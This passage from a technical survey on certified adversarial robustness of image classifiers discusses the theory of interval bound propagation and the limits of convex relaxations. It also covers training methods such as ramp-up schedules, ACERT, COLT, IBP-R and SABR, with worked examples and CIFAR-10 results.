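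Accuracy under attack gives another check on the supposed limit. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* correctly classified 72.41% of test images under attack, almost five points above that limit. The limit could still hold, but only if the attack missed adversarial examples for about one test image in twenty.

### Interval bounds can be almost exact

Suppose, then, that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Some network must also compute it in a form that the verifier can handle. For interval bounds (IBP), Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that one always does. For any continuous function $f$ on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval $N^{\#}(B)$ satisfies

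$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,] \;\subseteq\; N^{\#}(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,]$$

for every box $B$, where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on that box. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most other common activation functions.

We can apply the theorem to the nearest-image rule by setting the logit of each class to minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. Within ε of an image, the correct logit is at least $-\varepsilon$ and every other logit is at most $-(g-\varepsilon)$, so the margin is at least $g-2\varepsilon$. If a network approximates these logits with a tolerance below half that margin, IBP certifies every image in the dataset. Loose bounds alone therefore don't force any loss of accuracy, provided the classes are more than 2ε apart and the network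 can be as large as necessary.

The construction explains why the network has to be so large. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues divide the input space into a grid and build a detector for each cell. The basic part is a step such as

$$t(x)=\max\big(0,\,1-\max(0,-x)\big),$$

which is 0 up to $x=-1$, rises to 1 at $x=0$ and stays there. Subtracting one steep step from another gives a function that is close to 1 on one stretch of a coordinate and close to 0 elsewhere. IBP treats the two steps as independent, which would normally loosen the bound. But both are flat outside a narrow transition zone, so there is hardly any variation left to exaggerate. A last step adds up the checks for all coordinates and switches on only if every coordinate is in range. Because a box may span many cells, the construction also slices the target function and approximates each slice separately, which keeps the total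 error small.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of a small image's 3,072 colour values into just two ranges gives $2^{3072}$ cells, a 925-digit number.

A better construction might need fewer units, but Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues show that no efficient method can convert every network into an equivalent one with nearly exact interval bounds. If one could, a single IBP pass on the converted network would give the range of the original network's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that finding this range to within any tolerance below 1/2 is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. So turning a robust network into a provably robust one may be infeasible.

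### Three points that defeat interval bounds

IBP can offer nearly exact bounds at best. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in class B and 0 in class A. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so boundaries at −1 and 1 make all three robust at every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows IBP to certify all three points at all of these radii.

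They derive this from a more general theorem, which they prove by induction over the parts of a network, but a shorter argument is enough for the three points. Let $m$ be the network's margin, positive for class A, and suppose IBP certifies everything. Then $m$ is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. Since $m$ is continuous, $m(-1)=0$, and likewise $m(1)=0$.

Let $l(r)$ and $u(r)$ be the IBP bounds of some neuron on the input interval $[-r, r]$. Both change continuously with $r$. The argument depends on the claim that *if a neuron's value equals its bound $l(1)$ at both $x=-1$ and $x=1$, then $l(r)=l(1)$ for all $r$ slightly below 1, and the same holds for $u$.* We check this claim neuron by neuron, starting from the input.

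- **The input.** Its lower bound is −1, which it reaches only at the left end, and its upper bound is 1, which it reaches only at the right end. The condition is never met, so there is nothing to prove.
- **A weighted sum.** IBP adds up one bound from each incoming neuron. The sum can equal its own bound at both ends only if every incoming neuron with a nonzero weight does so too. Their bounds then stay constant near $r=1$, and so does the sum of the bounds.
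- **A ReLU with a negative bound on its input.** The corresponding output bound is 0, and it stays 0 for $r$ near 1.
- **A ReLU with a positive bound on its input.** The ReLU passes this bound on unchanged. Its input must therefore equal the bound at both ends, and the claim for the input carries over.
- **A ReLU with a bound of exactly 0 on its input.** If this is the lower bound, the output is 0 at both ends, so the input is 0 there as well and the claim carries over. If it is the upper bound, shrinking the interval can't raise it, and the output's upper bound stays 0.

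We apply the claim to the output $m$. Its lower bound $l(1)$ can't be positive, because $m(1)=0$. If $l(1)$ is negative, then by continuity $l(r)$ is negative for some $r$ below 1. If $l(1)=0$, then $m$ equals its bound at both ends, so $l(r)=0$ for some $r$ below 1. Either way, IBP fails to certify the point 0 at a radius below 1, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem doesn't conflict with universal approximation, because it requires certificates at every radius up to the point where the boxes touch. At any single radius below 1, such as 0.99, a suitable network exists. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, and the theorem restricts accuracy there only if that radius is half the distance between the classes. Mirman and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting their result as an explanation of the gap between certified and standard accuracy.

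Their second theorem does cover a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. At radius α, IBP cannot certify $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of them for any such network, which is nine points at α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of points on a line if IBP doesn't have to prove it. The network's slope must change between classes, and the units that produce these changes stay active from there outwards. Their slopes largely cancel in the true function, but IBP adds their absolute values, so its error grows towards the ends of the row. Adding one ReLU to the same layer repaired the four-point example in an earlier section, but this doesn't extend to long rows. A deeper network can cut off each unit's contribution with a further ReLU.

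### What tighter relaxations can represent

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked the same question for the other common relaxations. They call an analysis *precise* if its bounds are exact on every box. They consider continuous functions made of straight pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. The table shows whether every single-input function of a given type can be computed by some network with a precise analysis. "CROWN type" means CROWN or DeepPoly with the same lower slope at every ReLU.

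| Type of function | IBP | CROWN type | Triangle | Joint relaxation of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone (only rising or only falling) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any | no | open | open | yes |

The absolute value function shows the difference between the first two columns. On the interval from −1 to 1, the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ has outputs between 0 and 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2 because it allows both units to reach 1 at once. No other network for this function has exact interval bounds on every box either. The triangle relaxation bounds the two units from above by $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, so its upper bound is exact.

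Tighter relaxations also give exact bounds for more of the networks that encode a given function. A convex function with several kinks can be built from one ReLU per kink, and each ReLU can be active to the left or the right of its kink. With the triangle relaxation, every combination of directions gives exact bounds, so the number of such networks doubles with each added kink. With the CROWN-type relaxation whose lower slope is always 0, only one network of this form has exact bounds. Baader and colleagues infer that training with tighter bounds could yield better networks if researchers overcame the optimisation problems described in the previous section.

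With two inputs, the advantage of the triangle reaches its limit. The larger of two numbers is

$$\max(x,y) = y+\max(0,\,x-y).$$

On the unit square, $x-y$ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line of the triangle is $(x-y+1)/2$. The bound on the whole expression is then $(x+y+1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 at $(1,1)$, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for this function has such an error on some box. In any such network, some point on the diagonal $x=y$ has a box around it small enough that each ReLU either keeps its state throughout the box or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this box, a single ReLU plus a linear term can replace the network without loosening the triangle bounds. The result is the formula above, whose error is half the box's side.

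The failure is surprising because the maximum rises with each input, so its exact bounds follow from two corners of the box. But like the three-point theorem, this result only rules out bounds that are exact on every box. Universal approximation also holds for the triangle relaxation, because its bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on the same network.

### Relaxing whole layers at once

Multi-neuron relaxations handle the two-input maximum correctly. Since both $x-y$ and 0 are at most $1-y$ on the unit square, a constraint that involves $y$ as well as $x-y$ can state that $\max(0,x-y) \le 1-y$. Adding $y$ gives the exact bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether such relaxations are always exact if they may use unlimited computation. They are not, as one small network shows. It has two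 inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

$$u_1=\max(0,\,-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\max(0,\,-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5),$$
$$f=|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|,$$

where two ReLUs form each absolute value. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1-1$, which is at most 1, so $f$ is at least 1. If one of them is zero, its absolute value alone contributes 1. The true minimum of $f$ is therefore 1.

The network can reach $(u_1,u_2)=(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where $f=0$. A relaxation that links only neighbouring layers passes such a set on to the rest of the network, and no later constraint can remove the midpoint. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, however many neurons in a layer it treats together. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

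Constraints that span several layers don't remove the problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev insert layers that pass $u_1$ and $u_2$ on unchanged, until no constraint reaches from the first part of the network to the second. This works against any relaxation whose constraints span a fixed share of the layers, as long as that share is below 100%. A verifier that has to be exact on every network therefore needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as branching. They also formalised all their proofs in Lean, a computer-checked proof language.

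One positive result is that, for every network and input region, there is an equivalent network on which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. This network ends with extra ReLUs that clip the output to its true range. But building them requires already knowing that range, and finding it is the verification problem itself.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev contrast this result with the impossibility theorem for the triangle, but their result concerns exact bounds on one region chosen in advance, while the triangle theorem concerns exact bounds on every box. Clipping also makes interval bounds exact on a single region. For example, $1-\max\big(0,\,1-y-\max(0,x-y)\big)$ equals the maximum of $x$ and $y$ on the unit square, and IBP bounds it there by exactly 0 and 1. The two-input maximum still distinguishes the joint relaxation from the triangle, because the joint relaxation is exact for it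 on every box. It is unknown whether that would help in training. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with multi-neuron bounds but leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Why existence is not enough

None of these theorems shows that today's loss of accuracy is unavoidable at the usual radii. The positive theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but for several reasons we may not be able to obtain it in practice.

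The universal approximation theorem allows as many units as the grid requires, whereas CNN7 has a fixed size of about 17 million weights for CIFAR-10. Nobody has determined the highest certified accuracy that any setting of those weights could reach.

Another is missing information. The nearest-image rule robustly classifies the test images only because it already contains their labels. A trained network must predict those labels from what it learned on other images, and it may still misclassify new images even if IBP certifies it on all its training images. Networks that limit how fast their logits can change, discussed in a later section, have the same problem.

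Finally, gradient descent may fail to find good weights that the architecture allows. The drop in IBP-trained networks' certified accuracy beyond seven layers, described earlier, is evidence of this. A deeper network can copy a seven-layer one if its layers are wide enough and the extra layers pass their inputs on unchanged. ReLUs do this exactly for values that are never negative, and IBP passes the intervals on unchanged too. The deeper network could therefore have matched the shallower one's certificates on the training images, where the drop occurred, but training found worse weights.

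## Do example weights and perturbation schedules improve the boundary?

Gradient descent on interval bounds often fails to find good weights that the architecture allows. Some researchers keep the relaxation but change how training uses it. They raise the perturbation radius gradually, initialize the weights differently, or treat some training examples differently from others.

### Raising the radius gradually

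Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss,

$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}(\varepsilon_t) .$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls slowly to 1/2, while the radius $\varepsilon_t$ rises from 0 to its final value. Lowering κ slowly gave higher standard accuracy. Gowal and colleagues consider the slow increase in radius, or *ramp-up*, more important and call it necessary. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. They trained their best digit network for testing at ε = 0.1 with a final radius of 0.2.

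The earlier example network, $m = h_1 + h_2 - 1$, shows why the ramp-up and the ordinary loss both help. At radius ε, the interval bound on the margin is $1-4\varepsilon$ at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and $1-2\varepsilon$ at (0, 2) and (0, −2). While ε is small, all four bounds are positive, and scaling up the output weights and the constant lowers the IBP loss. Above ε ≈ 0.32, the negative bounds at (1, 0) and (0, 0) outweigh the other two, so scaling down lowers the loss, which causes the over-regularisation already described. With κ = 1/2, scaling up lowers the combined loss even at ε = 0.4, because all four ordinary margins equal 1. The ramp-up lets the network separate the classes first, and the ordinary loss helps keep them apart while the hidden weights adapt to the bounds.

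*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) measured the effect of skipping the ramp-up for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, with a maximum radius of 8.8/255. Standard accuracy fell from 48.9% to 33.4% with κ = 0, and from 62.8% to 52.1% with κ = 0.8. Certified robustness also fell in both cases. A large κ thus only partly compensates for the missing ramp-up.

### What the convergence theory covers

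Wang and colleagues analyse IBP training at a fixed radius, for a two-class network with one hidden layer whose output weights stay fixed. They follow the interval bound $\underline m_i$ on each example's margin through gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\underline m_i}{dt}=\sum_j g_j\,H_{ij},\qquad g_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{\underline m_j}},\qquad H_{ij}=\nabla_\theta \underline m_i\cdot\nabla_\theta \underline m_j .$$

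The number $g_j$ measures how strongly example $j$ influences the weights. Training on example $j$ also raises the bound of example $i$ if $H_{ij}$ is positive, and lowers it if $H_{ij}$ is negative. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $H$ stays above a positive constant, the total loss falls exponentially.

$H$ stays almost constant in a very wide network because the weights of each unit barely change. In ordinary training, enough width therefore guarantees success. But with interval bounds, the upper limit on the initial loss grows with ε times the square root of the width, so extra width can't make up for a large radius. One of the theorem's upper limits on ε shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the training set cuts that limit to an eighth or less.

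Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digit 2 from the digit 5, keeping ε fixed from the start. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger ε, it settled near 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Other work has successfully trained digit classifiers at ε up to 0.4, with ε increasing gradually during training, but the theorem doesn't cover such schedules and so can't explain that success.

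### Starting weights and dead units

Ramp-up used to take a long time. One earlier method trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 passes over the data and raised the perturbation radius during 900 of them. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the long ramp-up to starting weights that make the interval bounds explode and to a tendency of IBP training to switch ReLUs off.

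To measure the explosion, they compute how much wider the average interval becomes from one layer's ReLU inputs to the next layer's. For a layer whose units each have $n$ inputs, the factor is

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W| .$$

Each interval sums $n$ terms, and the ReLUs between layers halve the average width. With the common Xavier initialisation, the width grows by a factor of $\tfrac14\sqrt n$ per layer. In CNN7 for CIFAR-10, $n$ is 576 or 1,152 in the convolutional layers after the first and 32,768 in the first fully connected layer. The factors from the second layer to the sixth multiply to about 117,000, so nearly all of the initial IBP loss at the target radius comes from the width of the bounds.

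Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the factor exactly 1. The scale of the weights doesn't affect tightness. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread, also reverses part of the effect. In the first pass over the data on CNN7, the logarithm of the total widening was 11.6 with the new starting weights and 16.3 without them. By the fourth pass, the values were 11.2 and 11.9.

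The second problem is that training can easily tighten the bounds by making ReLUs inactive. If a ReLU's input stays below zero throughout the box, its output is always zero and its interval has no width. An inactive unit can't bend the decision boundary and passes no gradient back. Batch normalisation counteracts this by centring the intervals nearer to zero. For CNN7 at ε = 8/255, adding it to every layer reduced the share of inactive ReLUs from 90.6% to 75.9%. Standard accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.3%, and certified accuracy from 30.1% to 34.4%. During ramp-up, Shi and colleagues also add penalty terms that keep the bounds tight and balance the numbers of active and inactive units.

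Their CIFAR-10 schedule has 160 passes, including one at ε = 0 and 80 with a rising radius. The radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the rise, then linearly. Plain IBP on the same schedule certified 33.0% of the test images at 8/255, only 1.4 points less than the full method. The larger gain was in total training computation, which fell by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with the best earlier methods. The full method's additions did less for CROWN-IBP. Batch normalisation raised its certified accuracy, but the new starting weights and the penalties made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that these help CROWN-IBP less because its linear bounds are tight for both active and inactive units.

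### Weighting examples by vulnerability

All of these schedules apply the same radius and weight to every training example. *Tactics on Refining Decision Boundary for Improving Certification-based Robust Training* argues that examples differ in vulnerability. It proposes weighting them accordingly and tuning the ε schedule automatically, for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, with tests on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

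Cross-entropy already gives more influence to examples with poor bounds, through the factor $g_j$ above. In the worked network at ε = 0.4, $g_j$ is 0.65 for (1, 0) and (0, 0), whose bounds are −0.6, and 0.45 for the other two points, whose bounds are 0.2. An explicit weight $w_j$ multiplies $g_j$.

Two examples are enough to show what such a weight can do. Keep only (1, 0) of class A and (0, 0) of class B, and let training change only the constant $c$ in $m = h_1+h_2-c$. The vertical part of the boundary is then at $x_1=c/2$. At ε = 0.4 the interval bounds on the two margins are $0.4-c$ and $c-1.6$. If (1, 0) has weight $w$ and (0, 0) has weight 1, the loss is smallest where the two pulls are equal:

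$$\frac{w}{1+e^{\,0.4-c}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c-1.6}} .$$

| Weight $w$ of (1, 0) | Boundary at $x_1$ | Certified by IBP | Truly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | neither | both |
| 1.3 | 0.32 | neither | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.02 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Doubling the weight of (1, 0) gains one certificate but pushes the boundary almost onto (0, 0). With a weight between about 1.15 and 1.54, (0, 0) is no longer robust and the network gains no certificate.

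The effect of example weights depends on how tight the bound is. If we could train on the exact worst-case margins and the network's outputs were ten times as large, both margins could be comfortably positive. Doubling one example's weight would then move the boundary only from 0.50 to 0.48, and both points would still be robust. With interval bounds and the same large outputs, the boundary would move to about 0.20. Moderate weights therefore change little when both examples can be certified, but when the bound is too loose for that, they mainly determine which example is left uncertified.

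Weighting examples by vulnerability requires a way to measure it. A common approach in adversarial training gives more weight to examples near the current decision boundary and judges nearness by the progress of an attack. Such measures can take only a few values and depend on the attack's path. The largest radius that IBP can certify depends only on the network and the example, but it reflects both the example's distance from the boundary and the looseness of the IBP bounds. In the worked network, IBP certifies (0, 2) and (0, −2) up to radius 0.5, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) only up to 0.25. Weights based on certified radius would therefore treat (1, 0) and (0, 0) as more vulnerable, although all four points are equally far from the boundary.

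### How the boundary moves during training

A decision boundary between two examples can't move away from one without moving towards the other, unless it bends. To describe this motion, take a point $\hat x$ on the boundary, where an example's margin $m$ is zero. If a change in the weights raises $m$ at $\hat x$, that point moves to the correct side and the boundary retreats from the example. Its speed, measured in Euclidean distance, is

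$$\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot \dot\theta}{\lVert\nabla_x m(\hat x)\rVert},$$

where $\dot\theta$ is the rate of change of the weights. The numerator is the rate at which the margin rises at that point, and the denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input.

*Everyone Matters* studies how fast the boundary moves relative to individual examples during adversarial training. The boundary moved away from some vulnerable points while moving closer to others. Such conflicts therefore occur even in training that doesn't use provable bounds, and a falling average loss can hide them. In IBP training, loose bounds can add conflicts that robustness itself doesn't require, as they do between (1, 0) and (0, 0) at ε = 0.4.

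A misclassified example can have a positive radius only after the boundary moves past it. Experiments with COLT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 indicate that misclassified training examples also affect certified robustness. Ordinary IBP training applies the full radius to these examples immediately. An alternative is to train for a correct prediction first and for robustness later.

### A separate radius for each example

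The method of Nurlanov and colleagues, ACERT, does this automatically. For each example it finds the largest radius, up to a limit $\varepsilon_{\max}$, at which IBP still certifies the prediction:

$$r(x)=\sup\{\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_{\max} : \underline m(x,\varepsilon)>0\},$$

with $r(x)=0$ for a misclassified example. Here $\underline m(x,\varepsilon)$ is the interval bound on the smallest margin over all rivals. The bound can't rise as the radius grows, so a standard root-finding algorithm locates the point where it reaches zero. ACERT then computes the IBP loss at $r(x)$ instead of at a common radius. Misclassified examples thus contribute their ordinary loss, and examples certified at $\varepsilon_{\max}$ contribute the usual IBP loss.

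For the examples in between, the bound at $r(x)$ is zero by construction. In a two-class problem their loss is always $\ln 2$, however large or small the radius is, but the gradient is still useful. By the implicit function theorem,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\underline m}{-\,\partial\underline m/\partial\varepsilon},$$

where we evaluate the right-hand side at the radius $r$. The denominator is positive, so a small step that raises the bound at this radius also enlarges the radius. This formula has the same form as the one for the speed of the boundary, with the certified radius in place of the true distance.

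In the worked network with $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.4$, the four radii are 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.4. Scaling up the output weights and the constant leaves the loss unchanged at the first two points and lowers it at the other two. ACERT thus removes the incentive that the IBP loss creates at ε = 0.4 to shrink the outputs, but this doesn't guarantee that the boundary stays in place.

Nurlanov and colleagues evaluate networks by the average certified radius, expressed as a share of $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Their *ART score* is the geometric mean of this share and standard accuracy,

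$$\text{ART}=\sqrt{\text{standard accuracy}\times\text{average certified radius}} .$$

In the table below, Fast IBP is Shi and colleagues' method, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 8.8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

| Data | Training | κ | Standard accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fast IBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast IBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% |
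| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% |
| TinyImageNet | Fast IBP | 0 | 25.08% | 21.06% |
| TinyImageNet | Fast IBP | 0.85 | 30.67% | 19.90% |
| TinyImageNet | ACERT | 0 | 32.66% | 21.38% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from tuning κ. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 increases Fast IBP's ART score from 44.9 to 50.5, while ACERT reaches 51.6. Comparing ACERT only with Fast IBP at κ = 0 would therefore overstate the benefit of individual radii. On TinyImageNet, tuning κ accounts for about half of the gain, and ACERT improves both measures.

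ACERT has a larger relative advantage when standard accuracy has to stay high. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% standard accuracy, its average certified radius is 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for Fast IBP. ACERT's radius is still only about 1.6/255. A training step also takes roughly 3.3 times as long, because finding the radii requires extra IBP passes. All these certificates come from IBP, which understates the robustness of networks that need a tighter verifier.

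### Different requirements for different mistakes

An example's radius can also depend on the rival class. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* argues that the boxes of similar classes may overlap, so one large radius for all pairs is too demanding. The method requires robustness at a smaller ε between similar classes and at a larger ε between dissimilar ones. The paper motivates this with a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 78.5% standard accuracy with ordinary training but only 42.9% with CROWN-IBP at 8/255, with about 30% of the images certified at that radius.

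Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* represents these harms in a cost matrix, then uses it to train and certify a classifier. Giving the sensitive examples more weight works poorly on its own in that setting, because training adjusts the base network while the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier built on it. The added weight can also worsen results on the other examples too much.

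With deterministic bounds, both ideas would fit into one loss:

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y} C_{yi}\,e^{-\underline m_i(\varepsilon_{yi})}\Big).$$

Here $C_{yi}$ is the cost of mistaking class $y$ for class $i$, and $\varepsilon_{yi}$ is the radius required against that mistake. Since $C e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln C)}$, a cost of 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin $m$ by 2.3 before computing the loss. These costs shift the boundary between particular classes, whereas an example weight affects the boundaries between the example's class and all other classes at once.

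If the radius between cars and trucks is smaller than ε, the network may still classify a certified car image as a truck somewhere in the full ε-box. Accuracy certified this way therefore isn't comparable with certified accuracy at a single radius unless researchers verify the finished network again at that radius. A smaller radius can be sensible if confusing cars with trucks does little harm, but their similarity alone doesn't establish that.

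### Gains on average and losses on hard examples

Example weights and per-example radii may raise an average by helping the examples that are already easiest. Randomized smoothing provides evidence of this. Its certified Euclidean radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of the input correctly, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 adds $0.025\sigma$ to the radius, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds $0.27\sigma$, about eleven times as much.

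*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that, in extreme cases, an improvement on easy inputs can add over 1,000 times as much to the average certified radius as one on hard inputs. With enough noisy samples, even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The paper also found that, compared with plain training on noisy images, the existing training strategies for smoothing all lowered accuracy on hard inputs and raised the average radius by improving the easy ones.

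ACERT's average is less vulnerable to this because no radius can exceed $\varepsilon_{\max}$. On ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has an average certified radius of 10% of the maximum and an ART score of 10. The average can be a better guide than the number of IBP certificates. In the four-point example, the original network is robust at every point and has an average radius of 81% of the maximum, although IBP certifies only two points at ε = 0.4. IBP certifies three points for the network that lost a bend, but that network misclassifies the fourth point and its average is 75%.

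The cap still allows one example's certified radius to grow while another's shrinks. In the two-example case, the certified radii are $(2-c)/4$ at (1, 0) and $c/4$ at (0, 0), as long as neither exceeds 0.4. Their average is 0.25 for every such $c$. Moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the radii from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.4 and 0.1. The ART score also stays the same, but (0, 0) is no longer robust at ε = 0.4. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii would reveal the change. At radius 0.2, for example, IBP certifies both points before the move and only one afterwards.

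## What happens when attacks and bounds are combined in one loss?

Adversarial training puts the decision boundary in roughly the right place, but the resulting network is hard to verify. Training on interval bounds (IBP) makes verification easy but lowers accuracy. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5% of ReLUs unstable in an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.18% in an IBP-trained one.

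A network trained only on attacks has too many unstable units for branch and bound to handle, since it may have to split any of them. A network trained only on bounds is simpler than branch and bound needs. With a loss between the two, training can aim for a network that a complete verifier can just about handle. The attack term keeps the decision boundary close to where it is accurate, the bound term keeps the number of unstable units low, and branch and bound handles the rest after training. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, left 3.67% of the units unstable. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all current state-of-the-art methods combine adversarial training with IBP-based training.

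### COLT: attacks inside a layer's relaxation

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, trains a network in stages. At stage $j$ it freezes the first $j$ layers and computes a set $C_j(x)$ that contains everything these layers can output from the ε-box. It then runs an attack inside this set and trains the remaining layers, $g_j$, on the point that the attack finds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out the full objective, whose core is

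$$\max_{z\in C_j(x)} L\big(g_j(z),y\big)\;+\;\rho_j\sum_k \max(0,-l_k)\,\max(0,u_k) .$$

The sum runs over the ReLUs of the next layer, whose inputs lie in $[l_k,u_k]$. Each product is positive only if its ReLU is unstable. COLT also penalises large weights and moves gradually from one stage's loss to the next.

The set $C_j(x)$ is a zonotope, the shape that DeepZ's bounds describe. In the worked network $m=h_1+h_2-1$ with ε = 0.4, the zonotope after the ReLUs is exact around (1, 0), so an attack inside it finds the true worst-case margin of 0.2. Around (0, 0), the zonotope contains the point $h_1=h_2=0.6$, which no input produces. At this point, $m=0.2$, so the last layer would also have to learn to classify it correctly.

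In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out that no gradient reaches the frozen layers in COLT's staged training, so the later layers learn to tolerate loose bounds but the earlier ones never learn to produce tight bounds. COLT is also slow, taking almost two days to train a four-layer network.

### IBP-R: a penalty on the relaxation's area

IBP-R, the method of De Palma and colleagues, trains all layers together. It attacks the image in an enlarged box and adds a penalty on every ReLU in the network:

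$$\max_{x'\in B_{a\varepsilon}(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_k \max(0,-l_k)\,\max(0,u_k),\qquad a\ge 1.6 .$$

For an unstable unit, $\tfrac12|l_k|u_k$ is the area of the triangle relaxation. IBP supplies the intervals $[l_k,u_k]$, but the loss contains no bound on the margin. The larger attack radius makes the network more robust than it needs to be, which also makes the proof easier.

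In the worked network, the penalty is zero around (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), where every ReLU is stable, although the IBP loss penalises (1, 0) heavily. Around (0, 0), both units are unstable with $l=-0.8$ and $u=0.8$, so each triangle has an area of 0.32. The penalty applies only where the linear relaxation is inexact and branch and bound has to split.

IBP-R drops the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, because a tighter relaxation helps little when there is no robustness to prove. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 61.97% certified accuracy in less than a third of COLT's training time. At ε = 8/255, it reached only about 28%, compared with about 35% for IBP training.

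### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

SABR keeps the IBP loss but computes it on a smaller region. It first runs PGD to find a point $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with high loss. It then chooses a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the centre from $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ just far enough inwards for the small box to fit inside the original one:

$$x_\lambda=\Pi_{B_{(1-\lambda)\varepsilon}(x)}\big(x_{\mathrm{adv}}\big),\qquad L_{\mathrm{SABR}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-\underline m_i(x_\lambda,\,\lambda\varepsilon)}\Big).$$

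Here $\underline m_i(x',r)$ is the interval bound on the margin over the box of radius $r$ around $x'$. The loss equals the IBP loss when λ = 1 and approaches the adversarial loss as λ approaches 0.

At (1, 0) in the worked network, the worst inputs have $x_1=0.6$. The small box extends from there to $x_1=0.6+0.8\lambda$, and its width in $x_2$ is also $0.8\lambda$. Interval arithmetic then gives

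$$\underline m = 0.2-0.8\lambda .$$

The same formula holds at (0, 0) if the attack finds the worst point. At (0, 2) and (0, −2), IBP is exact and the bound is 0.2 for every λ.

This changes how far the boundary must be from each point. If we shift the boundary by changing the constant in $m$, the SABR bounds at (1, 0) and (0, 0) are positive only if the boundary's vertical part is more than $\varepsilon(1+\lambda)$ from each point. At λ = 0.1 that distance is 0.44, compared with 0.8 for IBP and 0.4 for robustness itself.

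The incentive to shrink the outputs also depends on λ. For λ below 0.25, all four bounds are positive, so scaling up the output weights and the constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero without moving the boundary. For λ of 0.5 or more, with the hidden weights fixed, the loss is lowest when the outputs are zero, which is the same over-regularisation seen in plain IBP.

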